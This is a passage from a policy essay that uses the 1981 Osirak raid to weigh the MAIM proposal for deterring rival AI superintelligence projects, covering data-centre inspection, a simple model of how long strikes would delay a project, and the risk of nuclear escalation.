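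An earlier line would bring back the dilemma that Yadlin saw in attacks on reactors, which are easier to carry out early, when the evidence is weaker. A limit on the size of data centres, for example, would catch a dangerous project early, along with many harmless ones.

The lack of a clear deadline for striking an AI project could make governments more patient or less. Without a reactor about to start up, nobody can show that a strike must happen this week or promise that it can wait until next month. In 1981 Israel's two estimates of when the reactor would start were about two months apart. For AI, experts disagree about whether the critical stage would last days or years, and a nervous leader could use that uncertainty to justify attacking at almost any time.

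### What inspectors could count

At Osirak, the IAEA could measure a definite quantity, kilograms of uranium. The obvious equivalent for AI is chips. Inspectors could count them but couldn't tell from the count how they were being used, because the same chips can process customers' questions in the morning and run experiments on new AI systems in the afternoon. Roger Richter had a similar complaint about counting fuel at Osirak.

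No international body inspects AI data centres as the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha. Hendrycks and Khoja mention proposals for location verification, which would confirm where chips are, and for AI-assisted inspection of data centres. They describe the work so far as "early yet promising". Location checks could help uncover smuggling or a hidden site, but would not show a project's purpose. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more about its purpose, though companies and armed forces would worry about exposing their secrets.

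Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect states to rush into any of this without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage would give them one. Delaney also considers verification essential. Without it, he writes, each side would feel pressure to break the arrangement before the other did.

Osirak is an awkward precedent for this plan because Israel bombed a reactor that was under inspection. A government that remembers this may even fear that inspectors' reports would help an enemy choose targets. Defenders of MAIM can answer that the threat would apply only to particular activities, so a state that passed inspection would be safe. But it would be safe only if its rival believed the inspectors, and Israel did not believe the ones at Osirak.

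For now, states depend on spying to monitor rival AI projects, and the weak security of AI companies makes this easier. Spying is the closest equivalent to having French technicians at Osirak. Delaney suggests that policymakers who favour MAIM not aim for the strictest level of computer security, so that rivals can keep watching. But the same weaknesses could let thieves copy the weights, including a terrorist group that no threat of sabotage would deter. The French presence at Osirak did not create a similar risk, because the technicians could not take the reactor with them.

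Large sites, at least, are difficult to hide. Iran's video in April mapped the undisclosed location of Stargate UAE, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was correct. Osirak's location was also known, however, and the difficulty in that case was a different one.

### How long an attack would delay a project

The delay model used earlier for Iraq can also describe an AI project, again with illustrative numbers. As before, *k* is the owner's effort after the strike as a multiple of its effort before. Suppose a project has 24 units of work left and completes one a month, so it will finish in 24 months. An attack then destroys its main data centre. The developers lose 6 months moving to other sites. The scattered computers there work less efficiently, and the remaining work rises to 30 units. It does not rise further because the staff and the copies of their models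 survive.

| What happens after the attack | *k* | Months to finish | Compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort stays the same | 1 | 6 + 30 = 36 | 12 months later |
| The government lends half as many computers again | 1.5 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 2 months later |
| Effort doubles | 2 | 6 + 15 = 21 | 3 months earlier |
| A chip shortage cuts effort by a quarter | 0.75 | 6 + 40 = 46 | 22 months later |

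The attack backfires if *k* exceeds 30 / (24 − 6), or about 1.7. In the Iraqi example that threshold was about 2.7, because losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a much longer route. An AI developer that loses a building can carry on with the same methods, so it needs less extra effort to make up the lost time.

The last row of the table is the most favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja. If the attacker can also stop new chips from arriving, the owner cannot respond by trying harder, and the delay nearly doubles. But the most advanced chip factories serve customers worldwide, so attacking them would hurt many countries uninvolved in the project, and possibly the attacker too.

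A late strike is less likely to backfire than an early one, but it gains less time if the developers' effort stays the same. Suppose the attacker waits until only 6 units of work are left, and the move again adds a quarter, making 7.5. With unchanged effort, the project finishes in 13.5 months instead of 6, a delay of 7.5 months. Extra effort could not make this strike backfire, because the stoppage alone lasts 6 months, as long as the project had left to run. If the developers have already finished the model and copied it, a strike gains nothing.

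All of these figures assume a steady pace, but AI companies keep adding computers. Suppose the pace doubles every year, reaching 2^(*t*/12) units a month after *t* months. Without an attack, the original 24 units take about 15.1 months. If the project stops for 6 months and then returns to the pace it would have reached anyway, it finishes the 30 units after about 19.8 months. The delay falls from 12 months to just under 5, because the months it lost were the slowest ones. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would need a long bombing campaign, rather than a single raid, to destroy new data centres as they opened.

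A short delay could still be valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can set up a more stable, verifiable arrangement. But the attack might make an agreement harder to reach by giving the victim new reasons to hide its work.

### From rival companies to a secret state programme

After the Osirak raid, Saddam turned an aimless nuclear effort into an organised, secret one. American AI development is split among competing companies, and a foreign attack would give Washington a strong reason to bring them together under guard. Before building anything new, the government could move computers from serving customers to research, which would raise *k* almost at once. Wildeford and Delaney think a determined military project might then move into hardened or underground sites.

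Iraq's scientists lacked direction in 1981, but the leading AI companies already have clear goals, money and skilled staff, so a government could not improve their work simply by putting someone competent in charge. Iraq could increase its number of scientists about 17-fold because it had started with a few hundred. Doubling an AI effort in which one phase of one site costs $30 billion would be much harder, especially if the attack frightened investors. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that protecting AI projects against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and money that it would badly damage a developer's ability to compete.

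An attack on an AI project therefore seems more likely to make it secret and put it under military control than to double the effort behind it. That could still leave the attacker worse off, because it might delay the project by a year but lose the ability to monitor it, as outsiders did in Iraq.

The victim might also negotiate. Delaney thinks American voters would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI in return. But he acknowledges that American politicians might not dare to look weak. Israel made no comparable offer to Iraq in 1981, so Saddam could not have obtained limits on Israel's programme by giving up his own.

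### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

Iraq could do little to punish Israel in 1981, whereas the United States and China can destroy each other's cities. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous than a cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it might look like the start of a wider attack than the attacker intended.

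Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence rests on a promise to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because it sees the project as a threat, so it does not need forces that could survive a first strike. This answers the complaint that the two systems work differently, but not the concern that the victim would retaliate.

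MAIM's defenders also cite American warnings about cyberattacks as a vague threat that works, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the example may help their critics more, because if fear of American retaliation has protected the grid, it could also protect a data centre that draws electricity from it. A better defence of MAIM is that sabotage could start very small, since nobody would begin a nuclear war over one corrupted training run. But small acts of sabotage also cause the shortest delays, and the more a state relied on larger ones, the more it would have to fear the response.

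The attacker's position would be different too. Israel was the stronger country, and by most accounts it already had the weapon it was trying to keep from Iraq. Under MAIM, the state most tempted to attack is the one behind in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

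A nuclear power lagging in AI would be less desperate if its own weapons could still protect it. Delaney reports the argument that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, because a state can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive. The lagging power has less reason to attack than Israel thought it had in 1981 if this argument is right, and more reason if it is wrong.

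Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its project under threat loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. A little algebra makes the objection clearer. Let *V* be the value of success to the state, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further loss that failure would bring, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Counting a halt as zero, the state does better to continue if

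(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*

If *C* is zero, continuing is worthwhile whenever sabotage might fail. If *C* is a quarter of *V*, the threat deters only if sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on *C*, and the easiest way to raise *C* is to increase the danger of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

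Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens and hides its AI projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, fortified race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. Begin did not have to weigh these dangers when he sent eight F-16s to Baghdad, because Iraq could neither fortify the reactor in time nor threaten Israel with nuclear retaliation.
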